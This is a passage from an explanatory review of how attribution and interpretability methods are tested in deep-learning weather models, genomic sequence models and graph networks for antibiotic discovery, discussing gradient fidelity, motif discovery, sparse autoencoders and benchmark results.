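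In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by simulating two-dimensional convection, the process that Lorenz had simplified, and taking the adjoint from the same equations that produced the training data. They trained four networks on these data and compared the networks' gradients with the adjoint. A relative error of 0 means that the gradients match the adjoint exactly.

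| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of the gradient | Cosine similarity with the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, but only the first had a gradient that resembled the physics. The other three gradients had larger relative errors than a map of zeros, which would score 1. Forecast accuracy has some relevance, since the best forecaster also had the best gradient, but the second-best forecaster's gradient was no better than the worst forecaster's. This supports the Lorenz result in a larger system, although the Lorenz study compares different states of one network and this one compares different networks. Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested operational models for the same gap between forecast accuracy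 and gradient accuracy.

### When no reference exists

Chen and colleagues also studied a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They had no adjoint for it, so they checked instead that the gradients were consistent across 11 events, predicted the network's response to larger changes, and fitted known precursors such as weakening trade winds. The first two checks are necessary but weak, because a network can make the same mistake in every event, and the gradients of all four convection networks described those networks' responses well even when the physics was wrong. The third check is stronger, but it cannot confirm a previously unknown precursor.

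Explanations of long weather forecasts are also hard to check against physics adjoints, which assume that small differences grow linearly. That assumption usually fails after a few days. Doyle and Lloveras used GraphCast's gradients to trace the five-day forecast errors for Storm Pedro, which hit western Europe in February 2026, back to troughs and other features upstream. They consider such gradients valid for ten days or more and point out that physics adjoints cannot reach that far. This longer range is a large part of the gradients' appeal, but it also means that no physics adjoint can check them that far out. Researchers could still check them with an ordinary physics-based forecast, by changing the starting state as the gradient indicates, running the model forward, and seeing whether the storm changes as predicted.

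Some researchers already use these gradients to draw conclusions about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, repeatedly adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched what later happened. Higgs and colleagues report that such corrections cut ten-day errors by 86%. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the same approach to separate errors in the starting data from errors in the model. But an improved forecast shows only that GraphCast can forecast accurately from some starting state, and the adjustment may partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. If the corrected state is closer to the real atmosphere, it should also improve forecasts from unrelated models.

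A model's skill at forecasting familiar weather is also a poor guide to its skill in conditions it wasn't trained on. Sun et al. (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a model without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Models trained on strong storms in one region showed some ability to forecast them in another.

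A possible remedy is to train networks on derivatives as well as forecasts. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) measures the average rates at which nearby states separate or converge in different directions. Networks trained only on forecast error sometimes got only the fastest growth rates right, while networks trained to match the true derivatives got nearly all the rates right for most systems. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) finds that matching paths and derivatives still leaves the curvature of the learned equations poorly determined, and proposes also matching derivatives at slightly perturbed states. For the real atmosphere, this training would need derivatives that scientists already trust, and a network trained on an adjoint without convection could learn to omit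 it too.

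## Finding regulatory patterns in DNA

Networks trained on DNA can also predict well but have wrong derivatives. The derivatives matter because biologists often train these networks less for the predictions than for the patterns behind them. In the Lorenz system, the derivatives were wrong because the training data hardly varied in some directions. In DNA sequences, the data never vary in one direction at each position, so researchers can identify and remove the part of the error that arises there.

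### Motifs and sequence-to-function models

DNA is a long string made up of four bases, A, C, G and T. Regulatory stretches of DNA control how active a gene is in a given type of cell. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns, known as motifs, in these stretches. GATA1, for example, binds to sequences such as GATAA and GATTA. The spacing, order and orientation of motifs (their syntax) also affect how active the gene is.

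A sequence-to-function model predicts what a laboratory assay would measure on a stretch of DNA, such as where a protein binds, whether the DNA is open enough for proteins to reach it, or how active a gene is. A motif, a short DNA pattern that a protein recognizes, is more general than a prediction for one sequence because it can recur at thousands of places in the genome. Finding a motif also suggests which protein is at work and can explain why a mutation that disrupts the pattern might cause disease.

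### Mutating every base

In silico mutagenesis is occlusion adapted to DNA. No base is blank, so the method replaces each base with the other three in turn and records how the output changes:

$$\Delta_{l,b} = f(x_{l \to b}) - f(x)$$

Here $x_{l \to b}$ is the sequence with base $b$ at position $l$. Each score is the predicted effect of a mutation that could really occur, which makes it easy to interpret.

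Testing every single-base mutation across 200 positions takes 600 runs of the network, one per mutant, which is slow for a whole genome. Like occlusion, the method also has trouble with saturation, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. If a sequence contains two copies of GATAA and one is enough for full activity, no single mutation lowers the output, so both copies score zero.

### DeepLIFT's rules

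DeepLIFT, the basis of DeepSHAP, needs only one backward pass and works even where saturation makes the gradient zero. It assigns each ReLU a multiplier, which is the change in the ReLU's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input (the Rescale rule). For an input to a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. To score a base, DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers along each path from the input to the output, adds these products, and multiplies the total by the input's difference from the baseline.

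The Rescale rule can miss one of two motifs that work together. Suppose the output is the smaller of two motif strengths, which a network can compute as $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At strengths $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the ReLU's input is −2 and its output is 0, so its multiplier is 0. The attributions are therefore $(1, 0)$, which gives the first motif all the credit, as Integrated Gradients did.

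A second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive part of the ReLU's input (+1, from $x_1$) from the negative part (−3, from $x_2$) and averages each part's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. Adding +1 first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, but adding it after −3 changes nothing, so its average effect is ½. Adding −3 first changes nothing, but adding it after +1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its average effect is −½. The formula subtracts the ReLU's output, so $x_1$ scores $1 - ½ = ½$ and $x_2$ scores $0 - (-½) = ½$, which are the Shapley values.

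Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial 200-base sequences with inserted motifs for the transcription factors GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences containing both. On this task, Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally scored a strong TAL1 motif at zero or less, although the answer depended on it. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. Using it in the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier, probably because it assigned importance to motif detectors that had not fired. The test suits a rule designed for combinations, so it does not show that DeepLIFT is generally better for DNA.

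### From scores to motifs

An attribution covers only one sequence, so finding motifs, which recur across sequences, requires comparing many attributions. TF-MoDISco, a clustering tool from the research group that developed DeepLIFT, does this. A user first scores every base in thousands of sequences, usually with DeepLIFT or a similar method. The tool then cuts out short, high-scoring stretches, groups similar ones, and combines each group into one motif.

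For example, the high-scoring stretches might include TTGATAAG, AGATAACC and CTTATCAG. DNA has two strands, read in opposite directions, on which A pairs with T and C with G, so the third stretch is CTGATAAG on the other strand. All three can then be aligned on GATAA. The bases around it vary, so they show up only weakly in the combined pattern.

Clustering helps because random errors in single attributions rarely form the same pattern twice. Errors that recur across sequences remain after clustering, as they did in the pooled X-ray maps. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) found that TF-MoDISco recovered many relevant motifs but also many duplicates and patterns that matched no relevant motif. They say this kind of pipeline typically takes over ten times as long as training the network. They were promoting a rival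 method, but they ran both methods on the same data.

### A gradient the data cannot determine

Networks usually receive each base as four numbers, with A as $(1,0,0,0)$, C as $(0,1,0,0)$, and so on. The four entries always sum to 1. Take any network $f$ and build another by adding a term for one position:

$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The bracket is zero for every DNA sequence, so $f$ and $g$ make the same predictions, and no training or test data can distinguish them. But each of the four derivatives at that position is larger by $c$ in $g$, so the gradient map contains an arbitrary number unrelated to DNA.

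Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove it by subtracting the mean of the four derivatives at each position:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \tfrac14 \sum_b G_{l,b}$$

Suppose the base at a position is A and the gradient there is $(0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8)$. The mean is 0.8, so the corrected gradient is $(0.1, -0.1, 0, 0)$. A map of the uncorrected scores shows a tall letter A with a score of 0.9, which looks like part of a motif. But the predicted change in output from replacing A with C is only $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$. The corrected scores give the same difference, $-0.1 - 0.1 = -0.2$, because the correction subtracts the same amount from every base.

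The correction removes the part of the gradient that points out of the plane in which the entries sum to 1. In the example, the gradient makes an angle of about 85° with that plane, so almost all of it was spurious. Majdandzic and colleagues measured this angle in convolutional networks and found that it exceeded 60° at about 5–15% of positions in each map and 30° at about 20–40%. Networks that started training from larger random weights had larger errors, which makes sense if the training data don't constrain this part of the gradient.

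The researchers also made artificial sequences with motifs at known places, which served as a reference explanation, and trained each type of network 50 times. The correction consistently improved gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients. On real data, the corrected maps usually looked cleaner, but this is weaker evidence than the artificial data because the researchers picked several of the published examples for how well the correction worked on them.

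In silico mutagenesis needs no correction because it only runs the network on real sequences, where $f$ and $g$ agree. Gradients are less safe even after the correction, because real sequences occupy only the corners of the plane and the network can also behave oddly between them. For example, adding $c\,x_A x_C$ to the output also leaves every prediction unchanged, because a base is never A and C at once. But where the base is A, this term adds $c$ to the derivative for C alone, and subtracting the mean does not remove it. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying their correction, which seems right given that it takes one line of code, but it is still worth checking a surprising score by running the network on a few mutated sequences.

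The choice of baseline also offers some protection. If the baseline's entries also sum to 1, as the background frequencies of the four bases do, the offset cancels when Integrated Gradients adds up the four scores at a position. The offset does not cancel with an all-zero baseline.

### Four other influences on the scores

Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, review several other reasons why attributions for DNA can mislead. One is the design of the first layer, whose filters scan the sequence for short patterns. In an ordinary network, a motif is often spread over several filters and layers. Replacing the ReLU with an exponential activation makes each filter more likely to learn a whole motif, because the exponential amplifies strong matches and suppresses weak ones. For example, match strengths of 4 and 1 have a ratio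 of 4 after a ReLU but about 20 after an exponential. In one set of networks that Majdandzic and colleagues tested, those with exponential activations had clearer motifs even before the correction.

A network may also learn a function whose output changes erratically between similar sequences. Overfitting to assay noise can cause this without reducing test accuracy much. The predictions are then good but the gradients are unreliable, as in the stable lobes of the Lorenz system.

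Many newer models predict a whole profile of activity along the sequence, but attribution methods explain a single number, so the user has to choose which number to explain. Suppose a base raises the predicted signal by 1 at one position and lowers it by 1 at the next. The base scores 0 if the user explains the total signal, but 1 if the user explains the signal at the first position. The PISA method avoids this choice by producing a separate attribution map for each position in the profile.

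Finally, a list of scores cannot show how motifs interact. Researchers can look for interactions by breaking two motifs separately and then together. If the changes in output are $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_{12}$, the interaction is $\Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$. The table shows three ways two motifs could produce an output of 1.

| How the motifs work | Break either one | Break both | Interaction |
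|---|---|---|---|
| each adds ½ | −½ | −1 | 0 |
| both are necessary | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| either is sufficient | 0 | −1 | −1 |

However, an interaction can be an artefact of the scale used to measure activity. Suppose each motif doubles the activity, so that a sequence has an activity of 1 with neither motif, 2 with one and 4 with both. The formula then gives an interaction of $-3 + 2 + 2 = 1$, but on a logarithmic scale the effects add up and the interaction is 0. A biologist who reports that two proteins cooperate should therefore also report the scale.

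### Relevance propagation on translation start sites

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are common choices for DNA, but *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues, 2022) recommends relevance propagation for finding translation start sites, where the cell begins to read a gene's message and build a protein. The start signal is ATG, but not every ATG is a start site. The surrounding bases, known as the Kozak sequence, help to mark the real ones.

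The team took 1,195 start sites that a convolutional network had recognised and made 600 single mutants of each. Of the 717,000 mutants, 18,682 changed the network's prediction to "not a start site". Many of these mutations created a stop codon, a group of three bases that ends translation, soon after the start. For each of the 18,682 mutants, the team checked whether each of seven attribution methods gave its highest score to the mutated group of three bases (or, for mutations in the Kozak sequence, to any part of that sequence). The table gives the success rates of five of the methods.

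| Method | All mutations | New stop codons | Other mutations after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 45.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.3% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 42.0% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

Relevance propagation outperforms Integrated Gradients by less than one percentage point, on one network and one task, which is a weak basis for recommending it. Whether a mutation is found depends far more on its kind than on which of the top four methods is used. All four find nearly every new stop codon and almost none of the other mutations after the start.

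A method can fail this test and still be right about how much each base contributes. If the evidence for and against a start site is nearly balanced, a mutation with a small effect can change the prediction even though other bases contribute more. A method that correctly ranks those other bases higher would then fail. Someone who wants to know which mutations change the prediction can look directly at the predictions for the mutated sequences.

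### A network with readable motifs

Tseng and colleagues, who work at the biotechnology company Genentech, avoid attribution altogether. Their network, ARGMINN, has a single convolutional layer whose filters are meant to be the motifs. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_o \mathcal{L}_o + \lambda_l \lVert W \rVert_1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $W$ holds the filters' weights, and the constants $\lambda_o$ and $\lambda_l$ set the strength of two penalties. The overlap penalty $\mathcal{L}_o$ grows when two filters respond to the same bases, which discourages the network from learning a motif twice or interleaving it between two filters. Two filters can still learn one half each of a long motif. The last term pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

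Attention layers then learn how the motifs combine. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, every attention layer uses the original filter outputs, so a high attention weight corresponds to a particular motif at a particular position. This removes one of the main objections to using attention weights as explanations, but a high weight still doesn't show how much the motif changed the prediction, or in which direction.

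On simulated and experimental data, ARGMINN generally missed fewer known motifs than an ordinary convolutional network or TF-MoDISco, and it found fewer duplicates. It also recovered the unusual arrangement of the REST protein's motif, whose two halves lie either side by side or about 9 to 14 bases apart. On simulated REST data, it reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for ExplaiNN, an earlier interpretable network that only adds up motif strengths.

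ARGMINN predicted better than its competitors on simulated data, where only motifs mattered, but not better than ordinary networks on experimental data. Tseng and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks exploit spurious signals, such as the overall share of G and C. However, some of those signals could be real biology that does not take the form of a motif. Tseng and colleagues also used ARGMINN to design DNA sequences, which other models predicted would be open in liver cells, as intended. No laboratory test confirmed this, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

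This design is worth trying for a team about to train a network on one assay, mainly to find its motifs. It doesn't help with a large model that someone else has already trained.

### Sparse autoencoders for DNA models

Some of the largest DNA models learn by predicting hidden or upcoming bases from the surrounding sequence, instead of predicting assay results. This is called self-supervised learning. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, call these genome language models and distinguish them from models trained on assay data, such as Enformer. An attribution for a genome language model explains why the model predicted a G at some position, which is rarely what a biologist wants to know. The model's internal activations contain what it has learned about genes.

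A sparse autoencoder tries to split those activations into understandable parts. At each base, a layer of the model produces a vector $a$, and each number in it usually takes part in representing many things. The autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites $a$ as a combination of a few entries from a long list:

$$h = \sigma(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d h + b_d$$

Training makes $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible while keeping most entries of $h$ at zero. Each entry of $h$ is an internal feature, a pattern inside the model that may turn out to be active on one kind of motif, for example. Attribution methods score input features instead.

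Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, extracted 8,192 internal features from the small model HyenaDNA and compared them with known binding sites on human chromosome 14. Some features matched a transcription factor's motif with fairly high precision, meaning that when they were active, they were usually at one of its sites, but the share of sites they detected varied. With so many features to choose from, the best match for any motif will look good partly by chance, so it needs checking on other chromosomes.

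The best-known example is Evo 2, which was trained on 9 trillion DNA bases (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports features inside the model that match protein-coding DNA, the folded shapes of proteins, and prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* finds that such features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 comparisons with known genomic concepts.

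*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost only in the prophages, while in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a correlation coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The single feature came impressively close to the classifier, given that neither Evo 2 nor the autoencoder had learned from prophage labels. But a biologist who had looked only at the genomes where it worked well would have trusted it too much.

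Most of this evidence consists of matches with known biology. Nagai and colleagues add that a model may split one concept over several internal features or merge several concepts into one feature. They recommend mutating the sequence to see whether the feature responds as its label implies. Causal claims are even harder to support. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies two models of gene activity in single cells; neither model reads DNA. It finds many internal features that match known biological pathways, but concludes from their low specificity for perturbations (6.2%) that the models mostly encode which genes are active together, not which genes control which.

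### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire has also used a sparse autoencoder to look for new biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease. The company Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model of DNA and its methylation (the attachment of methyl groups, which affects gene activity). A classifier on top of Pleiades detected Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in the blood. In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers used gradients to find the internal features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of its performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

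They then tested fragment length without Pleiades. From 2,478 simple measurements of fragment length in different regions of the genome, they selected 11 and fitted a logistic regression to data from 81 people. On 25 people from another study, the regression had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A regression on methylation alone had an AUC of 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79).

This is a good way to use an explanation, because the new classifier can fail even if the explanation of Pleiades is correct. The result is promising, but the two intervals overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to establish that fragment length generalises better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that the sample is small and that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. A larger trial is under way. For now, fragment length is a candidate hypothesis, so "biomarker"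 in the title is premature.

### Testing a motif in the laboratory

Even a perfectly faithful motif describes only what the model has learned. Most sequence-to-function models learn from a single reference genome, which contains only one version of each position. Nagai and colleagues report that such models predict unseen parts of the genome well but can be unreliable on mutated sequences. In silico mutagenesis depends on predictions for mutated sequences.

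A massively parallel reporter assay is its closest laboratory counterpart. Researchers synthesise thousands of versions of a regulatory sequence, attach each to a gene whose activity they can measure, and put them into cells. If the versions include every single-base change, researchers can compare the measured and predicted effects base by base. For example, if a model's map highlights GATAA and the motif is real, mutations in those five bases should change the activity much more than mutations just outside them.

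Single mutations mainly show what each motif does separately, so researchers testing a claim about syntax also need sequences in which two motifs are broken together or moved apart. They can also insert a motif into random DNA to test whether it is sufficient by itself. Most random sequences are inactive in mammalian cells, so a negative result may only mean that the motif needs partners. Researchers also have to measure binding to identify the protein responsible, because related transcription factors often recognise nearly the same motif.

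Many reporter assays test a sequence outside its normal place on the chromosome, so an effect seen there may not occur in the genome. CRISPR interference silences a regulatory element in its normal place, and researchers then measure the gene's activity to see whether the gene needs the element. Because the method silences the whole element, it cannot single out a motif. It can also miss an important element when either of two elements can keep the gene active. Silencing only one then changes nothing, just as mutating one of two GATAA copies changed nothing in the model, so researchers have to silence both together.

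## Finding antibiotics with graph networks

Predictions of what a molecule does to bacteria are easier to check than predictions of gene activity, because a chemist can often buy the molecule and test it. To explain a prediction, a substructure is more useful to a chemist than scores for single atoms. A substructure is a connected group of atoms, similar to a motif, that the chemist can keep while varying the rest of the molecule.

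### How the network reads a molecule

A graph neural network treats a molecule as a graph in which atoms are the nodes and bonds are the edges. Each atom starts as a vector that records facts such as its element, charge and number of bonds. In every layer, the network updates each atom's vector with information from the atoms bonded to it, a step called message passing. A relational graph convolutional network (RGCN) has separate weights for single, double and triple bonds, and its update is roughly

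$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \text{ReLU}\Big(W_0\, h_v^{(t)} + \sum_r \sum_{u \in N_r(v)} W_r\, h_u^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of atom $v$ after $t$ layers and $N_r(v)$ is the set of atoms joined to it by bonds of type $r$. After two layers, each vector contains information about atoms up to two bonds away. The network then combines all the atom vectors into one and uses it to predict, for example, the probability that the molecule stops bacteria from growing.

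Three common architectures differ in how they combine the features of an atom's neighbours. GIN adds them up, GCN takes something close to an average, and GAT weights them by attention. If one atom has two identical neighbours and another has three of the same kind, the averages are the same but the sums differ, so GIN is better at counting neighbours.

### Atoms and substructures

Indole is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen, nine atoms in all. Suppose a network outputs 1 if all nine are present and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine then has a Shapley value of 1/9, and every other atom has 0. The scores are enough to locate the indole, but they would be the same for a network that added 1/9 for each of the nine atoms. With one atom missing, the first network outputs 0 and the second 8/9. A chemist deciding which atoms to change needs to know which of the two is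 right and, as with DNA motifs, can't work that out from the scores alone.

Scoring pairs of atoms doesn't solve this. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset* that the indole rule has no pairwise interactions because it involves all nine atoms at once. A method limited to pairs would have to spread the effect over 36 pairs whose true interaction is zero. Proszewska and colleagues also found that some methods highlight atoms next to the relevant group, possibly because message passing spreads information between neighbours.

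Deleting atoms to measure their effect causes a different problem. If a program removes one carbon from a benzene ring, the other five form an open chain, but their vectors may still describe them as part of an aromatic ring (one made unusually stable by shared electrons). No such molecule exists, so the input is off-manifold. Proszewska and colleagues had to use the bare graph in some of their calculations because RDKit, a standard chemistry library, fails on broken aromatic rings. Other programs keep the atom but blank out its vector, leaving an atom of no element. Deleting and blanking define different value functions, so even exact Shapley values can differ between them.

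Swapping atoms is often safer than deleting them. Proszewska and colleagues checked what their networks had learned by substituting carbon for the atoms that defined each pattern. The F1 score for detection fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, so the networks relied on those atoms. But a swap can also produce an impossible molecule. Replacing the phosphorus in a phosphate group with carbon, for example, would require carbon to form five bonds, counting the double bond as two, and it can form only four.

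### From 12 million compounds to one class

The best-known use of explanations in this field is a study by Felix Wong and colleagues, summarised in the *Nature* research briefing *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023). The team tested 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and bloodstream infections, and found 512 (1.3%) that stopped its growth. They also measured how toxic the compounds were to three types of human cell. They trained graph networks on these results, then used the networks to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.

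The team then looked for the part of each promising molecule that accounted for its high score. They called this part a rationale, meaning a small substructure that the network still predicts to be active on its own. The search starts from the whole molecule and removes rings or bonds from its edge one at a time, so that the remaining atoms stay connected. Suppose a molecule with a predicted activity of 0.90 consists of two rings, a chain between them and a side group. Removing the side group lowers the prediction to 0.88, and then removing the first ring lowers it to 0.80. Removing the chain as well would lower it to 0.10, so the rationale is the second ring with the chain.

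A large molecule allows too many sequences of removals to try them all. Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go, runs many trial sequences and learns which removals are promising. In its usual form, it picks the removal $a$ from the current fragment $s$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average predicted activity at the end of earlier trials that made this removal, $P$ is the predicted activity immediately after it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours removals that have worked well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried.

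This search tests whether a fragment is sufficient for a high prediction, whereas occlusion tests whether it is necessary. If a molecule contains two copies of an active group, occlusion may miss both, as it can with two copies of a DNA motif, but the search would find one. The search's fragments may still be off-manifold because they are smaller than most molecules in the training data, but a connected fragment is usually closer to a real molecule than a ring with a missing atom.

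The team grouped compounds that shared a rationale into possible structural classes. It tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in these classes. One class worked against MRSA (*S. aureus* that resists methicillin and related antibiotics) and against vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, it reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

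In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton gradient across the bacterial membrane, which cells need to make ATP, their energy store. The rationales show only which atoms the network responded to, so they did not reveal this mechanism. The class is new in structure, but its mechanism may not be, since halicin, a candidate that the same laboratory discovered in 2020, appears to work in a similar way, according to the Broad Institute.

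The results in mice are still early evidence. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, around 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail by the end of phase I, the first stage of human trials.

### What the explanation added

The rationales helped the team decide which compounds to group together and test, but the evidence that the compounds work came from the assays. Those results don't depend on whether the rationales represented the network accurately. Even with accurate rationales, the compounds would have failed if the network had modeled the biology incorrectly.

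The enrichment suggests that the rationales led to better choices than the predicted scores would have, but the study has no controlled comparison with choosing by score alone. To make one, researchers could draw two equally long lists from the same predictions, one with the highest-scoring compounds and one chosen by rationale, and count the active compounds and distinct classes in each. Counting only active compounds could be misleading, because compounds that share a rationale resemble each other. If one is active, the others are more likely to be active too, so five active compounds may amount to a single discovery.

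A third list, with high-scoring compounds grouped by shared ring systems, would also help. Ordinary chemistry software can group them without using the network. If this grouping produced the same classes, the rationales would have added little beyond the predictions.

Rationales have a clear advantage over predicted scores because they indicate which substructure to test in a further experiment. A chemist can make some variants of the molecule that keep the substructure and others that break it. If the rationale reflects the real cause of the activity, most variants that keep the substructure should stay active, and most that break it should not.

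### Benchmarks with known answers

Nobody knows the complete set of atoms that makes a new antibiotic work, so researchers test explanation methods on simpler tasks. Early benchmarks were small or had uncertain reference explanations. MUTAG has about 200 molecules, labeled by whether they caused mutations in experiments. The usual reference explanation is a known pattern such as the nitro group, but Proszewska and colleagues note that the measured effect may depend on subtler factors.

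Their own benchmark, B-XAIC, avoids this by using labels that follow from a rule. It has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting boron, finding an indole and deciding whether there are more than four rings. The hardest patterns to detect are PAINS, a set of 480 known to cause false positives in drug screening. For most tasks, the rule also determines which atoms an explanation should score highly.

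The table gives two scores for each method, averaged over the tasks. The first is the share of molecules without the pattern in which the method singles out no atom, according to a standard outlier test. The second is the AUC on molecules with the pattern, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random atom in the pattern above a random atom outside it.

| Method | GIN | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
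| PGMExplainer | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.75 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.37 / 0.76 |
| Gradient map | 0.51 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.79 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 / 0.83 | 0.26 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.84 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
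| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 / 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.82 | 0.25 / 0.82 |

PGMExplainer fits a probabilistic model of how perturbing atoms affects the prediction. SubgraphX scores connected substructures with Shapley values to find influential ones, much as the antibiotic study searched for them with a different score. GNNExplainer learns a mask over the graph that preserves the prediction. Deconvolution, like Guided Backpropagation, is a gradient map with a modified backward pass.

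PGMExplainer and SubgraphX have the best averages of the two scores on all three architectures. Deconvolution ranks third of 14 methods on GIN and GCN but joint ninth on GAT, where its scores are the same as Guided Backpropagation's. This GAT probably has no ReLUs that the software can modify, so both methods reduce to an ordinary gradient, as Guided Backpropagation did on vision transformers.

The average is a poor basis for choosing a method, though. An explanation that gave every atom the same importance would never single one out, so it would get 1 on the first score and 0.5 on the second. Its average of 0.75 would beat 11 of the 14 methods on GIN. Proszewska and colleagues therefore recommend reading the scores separately. If a chemist already knows that a pattern is present and wants to locate it, gradient methods do better. On PAINS, a gradient map and Guided Backpropagation each had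 an AUC of 0.79 on GIN, compared with 0.62 for PGMExplainer and 0.44, worse than chance, for Deconvolution.

A low first score doesn't always mean that an explanation misrepresents the network, either. When a molecule contains no boron, the output may still be more sensitive to some atoms than to others, and a gradient map should show that. The benchmark measures agreement with the rule behind the labels, so it measures faithfulness only if the network learned that rule. GIN nearly did on most tasks, but GAT had an F1 of only 67% on indole, so some of its poor explanations may be due to the network rather than the explanation method. Across networks, explanation quality correlated strongly with F1 on indole (0.80) and ring counting (0.93), but hardly at all on detecting single elements.

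### Explaining a sudden loss of activity

B-XAIC tests whether a method can find a known pattern. Medicinal chemists often face a harder case, called an activity cliff, in which a small change to a molecule sharply changes its effect. Onawole, Blaskovich and Zuegg propose testing explanations on such cases in *A Framework for Evaluating Explainable AI in Antimicrobial Drug Discovery*. They collected 300 pairs of similar molecules in which one was active and the other inactive, and 300 control pairs in which both had the same label. Each molecule resembles one of three types of antibiotic: β-lactams (such as penicillin), fluoroquinolones or oxazolidinones.

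They compared three combinations of model and explanation method. One was a random forest on counts of 85 functional groups, with Shapley values. Another was a convolutional network that reads the molecule as a string of characters, with occlusion. The third was an RGCN, which they explained by blanking out whole rings and chains. The framework has four tests:

1. Do the highest scores include the core structure known to make the antibiotic work?
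2. Does the core's score change appropriately between the active and inactive members of a pair, and does the explanation identify the harmful change?
3. Does the average score have the same sign as the prediction?
4. Do five separately trained versions of the model give similar explanations?

In a draft of the paper, the random forest passed the first test for 97.7% of active compounds and the RGCN for 89.3%. The convolutional network passed it for 41.3% with a loose definition of the core and 0% with a strict one. But the draft's abstract says the random forest failed this test, and the University of Queensland (2026) states that all three models in the published study were good at spotting known antibiotic structures, so the draft's ranking is not a good basis for choosing between the models.

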